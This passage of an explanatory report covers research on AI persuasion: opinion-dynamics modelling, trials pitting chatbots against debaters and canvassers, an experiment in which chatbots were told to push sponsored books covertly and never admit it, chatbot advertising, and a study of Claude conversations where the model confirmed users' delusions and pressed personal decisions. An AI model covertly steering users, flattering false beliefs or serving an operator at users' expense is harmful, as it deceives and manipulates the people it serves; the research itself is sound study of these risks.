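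When they varied people's stubbornness and innate opinions on abortion, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, though this was the highest ratio among many combinations and not a typical one. The shift was greatest where innate opinions were almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. A ratio can also be high because the one-off bias is tiny, so we can't infer from the 8.9 figure how far opinion moved.

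### How realistic the model is

The result depends heavily on *λ*, which nobody has measured for people reading AI-edited posts. Researchers have tested Friedkin and Johnsen's original model in experiments and against real data, which supports the general approach, but they did not test the version with an AI editing the posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that connecting their model to actual opinions would take a large study on a real platform.

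The formula also keeps stubbornness fixed, although people may become more or less open to persuasion during a debate. The researchers simulated a variant in which people's stubbornness fell as their neighbours' views moved away from their own, and people with stronger opinions used the AI less. The size of the shift depended on these settings, but the average opinion still moved towards the side the AI favoured.

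The formula also assumes that the AI edits everyone's posts. If a random 60 per cent of people used it in the example with *λ* at 0.3, the average would settle at roughly 0.449 instead of 0.476. Real use is unlikely to be random. If the most active or influential accounts used the tool more than others, the effect would be larger than this estimate.

Neither the formula nor the simulations include a rival AI that pulls the other way. If half the users in the example had an assistant with a neutral point of 0.8 and the other half had one with a neutral point of 0.2, the assistants would pull towards an average of 0.5. Opinion would settle near 0.419, shifting a quarter as far as it did originally. The biases in the nine models would cancel out much less, because models from different companies mostly lean the same way. The researchers suggest this is because the companies train their models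 on much of the same internet text.

The simple formula for the AI also conflicts with some of the evidence. It has the AI pull opinions on both sides towards a single point, so with *ν* at 0.8, a strong supporter at 0.9 would sound slightly milder. But Röttger and colleagues found that AI usually makes people sound more extreme. The simulations avoid this problem by using curves fitted to real edits, though the amplification formula does not apply exactly to those curves.

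The model also cannot predict how quickly opinion would move, or whether other events would change it first, because a round does not correspond to a fixed period such as a day or a month. In every round, everyone posts about the topic and reads their neighbours' posts. In reality, most people rarely or never post about abortion or nuclear energy, and they also hear about these topics from newspapers, friends and politicians.

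Some of the model's simplifications probably make the effect look too small. People's innate opinions never change in the model, so if the platform switched the AI off, the average in the worked example would drift back to 0.40. Real opinions may not return fully, just as switching off X's feed algorithm did not undo its political effect. The model also assumes that an edited post influences only its readers, but in Williams-Ceci's experiments the assistant changed the writers' opinions.

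## Trials of AI persuasion against expert humans

In the largest trials of AI persuasion, the chatbot openly argued for a position, whereas people who used the biased writing assistants did not know that the software favoured one side. The trials measured how much one conversation can change people's views, what makes it persuasive and how much of the change lasts. The two main sets of trials come from overlapping teams at the University of Oxford, other universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

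### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Most participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model that argued for it, and rated it again. The team used 19 models and 707 issues, and randomly varied the model, its training, the strategy in its prompt and whether it had information about the participant. The average combination raised agreement by 9.4 points.

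| Change to the model | Gain in points | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | Companies that can afford it |
| OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 | OpenAI |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 | Anyone with an open model and enough test conversations |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Anyone who can write the model's instructions |
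| Personalisation | Less than any of the above | Anyone with data about the person |

Post-training therefore mattered more than size. The researchers tried two methods of their own. The first, training models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations, made no measurable difference to how persuasive they were. For the second, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change minds. At each turn the chatbot wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the participant saw the one this model scored highest. The 2.3 points in the table are the average gain from this second method on openly available models.

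The team also compared eight prompts, including some that asked the model to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or listen before arguing. The prompt that asked for plenty of facts and evidence worked best. Personalisation had little effect on persuasion, even when the model knew a participant's age, party, political views and reasons for their opinion. This is evidence against the common fear that chatbots with memory will be more persuasive because they know their users, at least for arguments about policy.

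Outsiders can copy much of this. A version of Llama with only 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when the second model chose Llama's replies. Kobi Hackenburg made the same point when the University of Oxford announced the results. But somebody still has to pay tens of thousands of people to state their opinions before and after a conversation, and in this case the model that scored the replies was a customised OpenAI product.

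An operator's advantage is that only it can change the model or the instructions behind the app that everyone else uses. Outsiders can customise some closed models for their own use, as the researchers did with GPT-4o.

### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 donation

The 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade better than people who do it professionally or competitively. The four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, a website matched each participant with a human or an AI, without saying which, who argued by text for one of ten British policy positions. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something other than politics.

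The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions everyone would argue, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The AI models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, followed the instruction that had worked best in 2025, which was to use facts.

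| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Even the most persuasive person had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI average in the same experiments. AI also outperformed humans on all ten issues, though by less when participants already leaned towards the position being argued.

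For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their average effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

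Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages closed the gap with the coached debaters. The researchers made some copies write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before each reply, close to the debaters' own pace. Normally the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. The estimated difference between the slowed version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

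The trials show that AI is better than expert humans at typed argument, a format that suits it. The website also stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. The trials did not test speech, and a debater on a stage or a canvasser on a doorstep faces neither restriction.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a conversation about something else, canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated more. These were small sums that participants had only just received, so the result may not apply to a monthly direct debit.

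### Why the number of claims matters

The researchers' explanation is claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The AI normally made about 37. When the researchers slowed it down, it made about 12, and participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7 points.

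Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. To find out whether AI had any advantage beyond this, the researchers fitted a model that, leaving out adjustments for things such as the participant's starting opinion, looks like this:

opinion afterwards = *a* + *b* × log(claims) + *c* × human

Here "human" is 1 for a human persuader and 0 for an AI. With the logarithm, going from 5 claims to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 20. If AI persuaded better than humans who made the same number of claims, *c* would be clearly negative. The estimate was −0.9 points, with an interval from −3.0 to 1.1, so most of AI's lead disappears once the model accounts for the number of claims.

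This is good evidence, but the researchers did not assign the number of claims directly. Slowing the AI changed its speed, the length of its messages and its number of claims together. The number of claims alone also can't explain why the slowed AI only tied with the coached debaters. It made about 12 claims per conversation, while coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6, or 54 per cent, which implies that they made fewer than five. Perhaps good debaters choose their facts better, or perhaps people find a slow partner less convincing.

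The trials also don't settle why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the effect. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of points as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one.

American experiments give the explanation mixed support. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the first of their two experiments, chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign video. But telling the chatbots to use information, in the same words the British team used, did not make them more persuasive overall. It slightly increased the effect of Claude and Grok and cut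 GPT-4.1's from 17.1 points to 12.7. This doesn't refute the claim density explanation, because the experiment compared instructions, not the number of facts the chatbots used. But an operator can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another.

An earlier American study gives more reason to think that the amount of text matters. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots were no more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Those chatbots wrote a median of 281 words per conversation, while the ones that beat the video a few months later wrote 614. But the later chatbots were also newer models with different instructions, so length may not explain the difference in results.

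### Why accuracy mattered little

In the 2026 trials, the total number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Participants could say whether they thought their partner had "lied or made things up", but their answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

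In the 2025 experiments, an AI fact-checker, which agreed fairly well with two professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive conversations, about 30 per cent of the claims were wrong.

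The errors seem to be a side effect of producing so many claims. When the 2025 team told one large Llama model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, neither set of trials suggests that an operator needs false claims to persuade people. The operator could choose true claims that all favour the same side, as Grok may have done on abortion.

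### How quickly the effect fades

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers recontacted participants, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again.

| Persuader | Effect at once | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

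Only the AI's effect was still detectable, at 14 per cent of its original size. But when participants in the fourth experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser donated detectably more than the control group.

The team registered its plans in advance for the main experiments but not for the follow-up, and the interval of 0.4 to 3.3 is wide. But even a small lasting effect helps to rule out the objection that participants in such trials just give the answer they think the researchers want, because few people would keep doing that for ten months.

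Most of the fading probably happens early. In the 2025 American study, 57 per cent of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, and the effect of a three-minute video by a teacher lasted about as well. If the chatbot's effect had kept fading at that rate, less than 1 per cent would have been left after ten months. The British trials found far more than that, which suggests that a small part of the change fades slowly or not at all. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, topics and scales.

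### From one conversation to a whole population

Suppose 3 per cent of adults have one such conversation. Average opinion across all adults then moves by

0.03 × 12.9 = 0.39 points

at once, and several months later by

0.03 × 1.9 = 0.06 points.

With the uncertainty in the follow-up, the second figure could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10.

The calculation assumes that these people respond like the trial participants, that they do not pass their new opinions on to anyone else, and that the AI always argues for the same side. If 60 per cent of the conversations favoured one side and 40 per cent the other, the immediate shift would drop from 0.39 points to 0.08. If an operator instructed the AI to favour one side, the shifts would not cancel out in this way.

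The number of people a chatbot reaches matters more here than how persuasive it is. Ben Tappin, who worked on both sets of trials, argues this for online persuasion in general in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025). The best post-training in the 2025 experiments made a model about 50 per cent more persuasive. Reaching 30 per cent of adults instead of 3 per cent would multiply the effect by ten, and a company whose chatbot most people already use might do that by changing a prompt.

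People may also have many such conversations, and nobody knows how the effects add up. Let *r* be the lasting effect of each new conversation as a fraction of the one before. After *n* conversations the lasting shift is

1.9 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹)

For ten conversations with each person, the results for a population in which 3 per cent take part are as follows.

| What each further conversation adds | Lasting shift per person | Lasting shift across all adults |
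|---|---|---|
| Nothing (*r* = 0) | 1.9 points | 0.06 points |
| Half as much as the one before (*r* = 0.5) | 3.8 points | 0.11 points |
| As much as the first (*r* = 1) | 19 points | 0.57 points |

The last row is very unlikely. In the 2025 experiments, people who initially disagreed changed their views the most, so as users come to agree, each conversation should change their views less than the one before.

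Research on partisan news points the same way but is not conclusive. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) cites one experiment in which a second exposure to like-minded news had less additional effect than the first, and another in which repetition had no additional effect. Its own experiment gave some participants two articles on legalising marijuana, a week apart. More than 7,000 people took part in the first round, yet the paper concludes that measuring the cumulative effect properly would take an unrealistic number of participants. That is much less of an obstacle for a company with hundreds of millions of users than for a university.

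Repetition can also backfire. In research described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 845 people saw messages about climate change several times. Those who viewed scientific authority favourably became more likely to support action, while those who distrusted it found the messages tiring and became less likely to. An operator that repeated the same message to all its users might divide them while barely changing their average opinion.

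### Who would gain from persuasive AI

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. In the first, influence goes to whoever can get and use the best systems, probably the companies, campaigns and governments that already spend the most on persuasion. They could replace their professional persuaders with cheaper and better AI. In the second, every side has the same systems, and influence goes to the suppliers, who decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

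The 2025 results weaken the first of these, since a small open model could match a leading commercial one from the year before. The second is closer to the operator's power, and equal access does not reduce it. The American trials show little sign that suppliers had used that power on the issues tested. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, the chatbots never refused to argue the assigned side, including for cheaper tuition for illegal immigrants and against a higher minimum wage. But outright refusal is the easiest form of bias to spot. A supplier could instead make its model slightly worse at arguing one side, and a campaign that used only that model would have trouble telling this from a weak case.

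The researchers also describe two possible benefits. Cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents, and people might end up better informed because AI persuades with information.

The benefit of cheap persuasion depends on how much it costs to get people's attention. The 2025 American study estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, including the cost of getting people to take part, compared with $100 for ordinary methods. That saving is useful but would not let a village charity match a national party, and the study found ordinary methods much easier to scale up. An operator pays almost nothing extra for attention, because its users come to it.

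Whether AI persuasion leaves citizens better informed depends on what it replaces. Political leaflets are selective too, and some of the models in the 2026 trials were more accurate than the human persuaders, although others were far less accurate. It also depends on whether people can take in 37 claims in 15 minutes. Participants could not tell good claims from bad ones, so any improvement would have to come from the companies that train and instruct the models.

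### From paid volunteers to ordinary users

People in the trials had agreed to take part, received about £12 an hour and discussed a policy for 14 minutes with a partner who was trying to change their mind. Ordinary users differ from them in several ways, and not all of these differences make the persuasive effect smaller.

Few people choose to have conversations like those in the trials. Political scientists distinguish receiving a message from accepting it, and the trials mainly measured acceptance. An operator can easily reach its users, but it can't make someone who wants a recipe discuss housing policy. People who would never volunteer for a study may also respond differently. However, AI's lead over humans held in people's first session and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the British team examined, so it does not depend on one unusual kind of volunteer.

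Whether people know they are talking to a machine seems to matter much less. Participants in the 2026 trials had to guess, but in the 2025 American study some people were told that the chatbot was an AI and others that it was a human. The estimated difference in effect was zero. An operator therefore has little to gain from hiding that its chatbot is an AI.

An operator could also hide its aim, which these trials didn't test. Participants could tell within a message or two which side their partner was on, and they could have argued back. Users who think a chatbot is neutral have less reason to argue, which might make it more persuasive. But a chatbot that has to look neutral can't send them 37 claims for one side. It has to be subtler, and the trials didn't measure how much persuasive force it would lose. The covert autocomplete experiments suggest that it could keep some, and trials of chatbots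 that recommend sponsored products examine a hidden aim in shopping.

The trials are closer to ordinary use in what happens after the conversation. Participants went back to their usual news, friends and arguments for months, as any user would, and the 1.9-point effect remained. If an operator kept up the same slant during those months, its users would also keep hearing it from the chatbot, unlike the trial participants.

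In a single chat, 12.9 points is probably close to the most that current models can shift a willing listener's views on a typical policy question. An unprompted remark in an ordinary conversation probably has much less effect. The 2025 study's estimate for the most persuasive combination of methods was only a little higher, at 15.9 points, though it was 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

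## Chatbots that recommend sponsored products

Advertising gives operators a commercial reason to influence what their users choose. In May 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertisements and AI "uniquely unsettling", and had described advertising as a "last resort". But the company was spending far more than it earned. Digiday's *From hatred to hiring* (2025) describes leaked documents from April 2025 that forecast $25 billion from free users by 2029. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in February 2026, and by August they were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year.

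### An experiment on choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a chatbot promotes sponsored products. In two preregistered experiments, they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. They randomly chose a fifth of the books people saw to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

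Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. About 400 people took part in each of five conditions:

- **Search:** the page listed sponsored books first, without a label.
- **Chat, listing only:** the chatbot showed sponsored books first, with their original descriptions.
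- **Chat, promotion:** the chatbot wrote its own descriptions, with instructions to push the sponsored books strongly and never admit it.
- **Chat, labelled promotion:** the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label.
- **Chat, subtle promotion:** the chatbot had instructions to promote the books without arousing suspicion.

Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again.

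| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book | Kept it once told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, listing only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat, promotion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat, labelled promotion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chat, subtle promotion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference. When the researchers told the same models to promote the sponsored books, the share of people who picked one rose from 26.8 to 61.2 per cent. The operator's instruction, rather than the conversational format, therefore caused the increase. Results did not differ significantly among the five models.

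The comparison is imperfect because the chatbot wrote its own descriptions only when it was promoting something. But even-handed descriptions would have given sponsored books little advantage, since the researchers picked those books at random.

The models promoted sponsored books partly by neglecting the others. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They almost always used superlatives for the sponsored book and gave its rivals caveats or a flat summary. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had described the alternatives without enthusiasm, though this is only a correlation because the study did not control which tactics the models used. Demonstrably false praise was rare, so this kind of steering would be hard to catch by checking facts.

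The subtle version helps show how much less persuasive a chatbot is if it has to look neutral, which the political trials left open. Measured against listing alone, subtle promotion had about 40 per cent of the effect of the hard sell.

### What people noticed and what labels changed

When the chatbot promoted sponsored books aggressively without labelling them as sponsored, fewer than a quarter of participants said they had noticed any bias, although those who did were usually right about which books it favoured. When it promoted them subtly, the share who noticed was not significantly higher than when it only listed sponsored books first.

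The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the labels may have helped somewhat, but they clearly didn't remove the effect. This comparison is slightly weaker than the others because the labelled group took part a few weeks after the unlabelled one.

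Even with labels, only 39.9 per cent of respondents reported bias. This figure probably understates how many saw the labels, because the survey asked whether they had noticed "any bias", and some people may not regard an openly labelled advertisement as biased. Other research suggests that labels are easy to miss. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that a substantial fraction of readers did not recognise a sponsored recommendation even when it was disclosed. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites a finding that users sometimes preferred answers with undisclosed advertising.

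Most people stood by their choice once they knew about the sponsorship, as Salvi and colleagues emphasise. But in the unlabelled promotion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book, about one in six, gave it up for the dollar. Five others in that group switched from the dollar to the book. The researchers did not offer a different book, so anyone who now wanted another title but still valued the sponsored one at more than a dollar had no way to show it.

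### How advertising in chatbots works now

ChatGPT's ordinary advertisements are much less intrusive than the promotion in the experiment. They are labelled and appear below the answer, and only adults on the Free and Go plans see them. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and says it keeps them away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer daily messages. By 21 October 2026, OpenAI was bringing advertising to a total of 89 countries, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*.

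OpenAI chooses advertisements based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their reactions to earlier advertisements. Users can turn personalisation off. OpenAI says that advertisers never see the chats, only totals such as the number of views and clicks. But advertisers can now supply email addresses or phone numbers to target particular people, as AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* reports.

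OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, says the company sells the space through a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". It gives no formula, but in the textbook version the operator multiplies each bid *b* by a relevance score *q*. The highest product wins, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up:

price = (*b*₂ × *q*₂) / *q*₁

In a made-up example, a $3 bid with a relevance score of 0.8 beats a $5 bid with a score of 0.4, because multiplying bid by relevance gives 2.4 for the first and 2.0 for the second. The winner pays $2.50 per click. A more relevant ad can therefore beat a higher bid, which makes knowledge of users' conversations valuable to the operator.

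Meta uses people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to target advertisements outside the chatbot. It announced in October 2025 that it would use people's interactions with the chatbot to personalise the posts and advertisements on its apps, such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who sees such an advertisement may not connect it with something they told the chatbot.

Other companies have put advertising into AI products. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, lists Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus. Perplexity, an AI search company, began experimenting with ads in 2024.

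OpenAI is moving closer to what the experiment tested. In September 2026, its *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an advertisement. The advertiser decides what information the agent draws on. CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that these agents will carry clear labels and stay separate from the user's original chat. The furniture retailer Wayfair is trying one, according to Digiday's *OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format*.

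In the experiment's closest condition, labelled promotion, 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored book. But that chatbot appeared to be comparing books on the reader's behalf. Someone who clicks "Chat with us" on a Wayfair advertisement knows they are talking to a shop, so they may be more sceptical.

### Company promises and outside checks

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a test of its promise that advertisers do not affect ChatGPT's answers. The company said in March 2026 that it had seen "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but did not say what those metrics were. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* mentions pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS, two outside firms that verify online advertising. Their job is to keep advertisements away from unsuitable conversations, not to test whether the answers favour advertisers.

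Outsiders could test the promise without OpenAI's help. They could ask the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts advertising, on a plan with advertisements and on one without. If *A* is the share of answers recommending the brand on the plan with advertisements, and *F* is the share on the plan without them, the estimated effect is

(*A* after − *A* before) − (*F* after − *F* before)

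Subtracting the change on the ad-free plan removes the effect of ordinary causes, such as good reviews of a new product. The test would miss a slant that the operator applied to both plans or only to users with certain profiles.

Labels are easier for outsiders to check, since anyone can see them. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* reports that the labels on ChatGPT's ads have become less prominent. The ads used to appear in a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top, but the latest version drops the box and puts the label off to the side. OpenAI told AdExchanger that "people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad".

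The experiment gives little reason to worry about OpenAI's ordinary advertisements if the company keeps its promise, because even putting sponsored books at the top of the list had only a small effect. But an operator could easily break such a promise. The researchers made a neutral shopping assistant try to sell the sponsored books by rewriting its system prompt and letting it write the descriptions.

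### What a cheap choice can show

Choosing a free book may reveal little about how people buy a car or form political opinions. The experiment supports this doubt, because most participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked, even though the books cost $7.40 on average. In a pilot, almost everyone preferred $2.

Small preferences like these are easy to overturn. Suppose a reader values the sponsored book at *v*ₛ and the best alternative at *v*ₐ, and the chatbot's pitch adds *d* to the appeal of the sponsored one. The reader chooses it if

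*v*ₛ + *d* > *v*ₐ

When a person likes two unfamiliar novels almost equally, a tiny *d* is enough to change which one they choose. A rise of 34 percentage points in sponsored choices could therefore come from a very small change in what each person thought of the books. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up online, whereas many people would look up an expensive product before buying it.

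There is some evidence on larger purchases. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative, even though their instructions only mildly encouraged it. This shows that many models will follow an operator's commercial instructions at the user's expense. The test measured only the models' behaviour, as no travellers took part. A doubled fare is also easier to notice than a lukewarm description of a novel.

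The same paper found that users can defend themselves with a short request, such as asking for a table. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on ten open models, and to zero on two OpenAI models. But users have to think of asking, and few of the book buyers suspected anything.

The objection holds for beliefs, since people usually know more about their own politics than about an unfamiliar thriller, and the lasting effects in the political trials were small. It is weaker as a defence of commercial steering, because much everyday shopping consists of choosing between similar, inexpensive products. An operator that redirected a third of those choices could earn a great deal without changing anyone's convictions.

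### Whether users would leave

Operators also have a commercial reason to stay honest. Schneier and Sanders argue that companies selling premium subscriptions will need to build trust. The experiment offers some support for this. People who learned that a chatbot had promoted books to them became about 5 percentage points less likely to keep the book they had picked, while search users' likelihood of keeping theirs hardly changed. A chatbot company caught slanting its answers could lose more trust than a search engine that sells its top results.

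However, users can only punish an operator for promotion they notice. On a five-point scale, participants rated their experience with the chatbot that secretly promoted sponsored books at 4.16. They gave the same rating to the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, and a lower one to the search page. An operator tracking satisfaction scores would have seen no warning sign. Schneier and Sanders also point to Google, whose paid results they say are sometimes indistinguishable from ordinary ones. Google has still earned more than $1.6 trillion from advertising since 2001.

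Advertisers can judge much more easily whether they are getting what they want. OpenAI updates their figures for views and clicks about every 15 minutes, and many advertisers have been unimpressed. More than 100,000 have tried advertising on ChatGPT, but AdExchanger cites an estimate that only about 60,000 were active in early October 2026. One media buyer told Digiday that the return on investment "just hasn't been there for the most part". If OpenAI wants to keep its advertisers, it has an incentive to make its ads more persuasive.

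Users' suspicion is a poor check on operators because users can be wrong. According to Schneier on Security, many people already believed that ChatGPT's answers contained paid placements before it carried any advertisements. If users suspect honest and dishonest operators alike, operators have less to gain from being honest.

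## What 1.5 million Claude conversations show about ordinary use

In the trials of political persuasion and sponsored books, researchers told the chatbot which side to take or which product to push. Ordinary conversations usually have no such instruction, but they can still affect what people believe and do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such effects in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the four authors worked for Claude's operator, Anthropic, at the time.

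### How the researchers sorted the conversations

The sample consists of 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations that consumers had on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7 per cent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one from "none" to "severe" in three categories:

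- Reality distortion means that the conversation could give the user false beliefs. In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information.
- Value judgement distortion means that the user hands moral judgements over to Claude. In a severe case, the user treats Claude's values as better than their own.
- Action distortion means that the user lets Claude make personal decisions or write messages that ought to express the user's own values. In a severe case, this happens across many areas of life.

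To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations in this sample. Models summarised them, grouped similar ones and described each group.

The ratings measure potential harm rather than confirmed harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user really values or does next. The researchers compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and so could override the patient's wishes, even if the doctor never does.

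Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Category | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Reality distortion came mostly from Claude agreeing with users and only rarely from Claude making things up. In some of the worst cases, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN" to people who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. In the second category, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave them. In the third, it wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them.

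The researchers also looked for signs that users had acted on what Claude told them. About 1 conversation in 2,100 suggested that a user had adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 that a user had done something inconsistent with their own values. Some users regretted sending messages Claude had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, because few people return to a conversation to report what happened. But they tested this part of the classification on only a handful of examples, so the true rates could also be lower.

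### What 76,000 conversations a day means

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues apply that rate to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

The same classifier would flag 76,000 conversations a day if the chatbot and its users resembled Claude and its users. That does not mean 76,000 people a day come to believe something false, because one person may have several such conversations and some users will ignore what the chatbot tells them. The 100 million is a round figure chosen for illustration, not Claude's actual traffic.

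The estimate also depends on how accurately the classifier identifies rare cases. It rated about 1,140 of the 110,233 screened conversations, or roughly 1 per cent, as severe in this category. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 200 of the screened conversations, nearly half of its severe ratings would be errors.

To check the classifier, the researchers had a person label 50 conversations. Opus gave the same rating as the person in 74 per cent of them and came within one level in 96 per cent. Fifty conversations are too few to detect an error rate of 1 in 200. Many of the errors would probably be moderate cases rated one level too high, and those cases might still be worrying. In a separate test, the first screening wrongly removed about 12 per cent of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential in any category.

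### Subjects, trend and users' ratings

About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category. The share was about 5 per cent for society and culture, and about the same for health and wellness. It was below 1 per cent for software development, which accounted for around 40 per cent of all conversations.

About 1 conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Potential for distortion was generally more common when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. These are correlations, and people in a crisis may ask more of the questions that chatbots answer badly.

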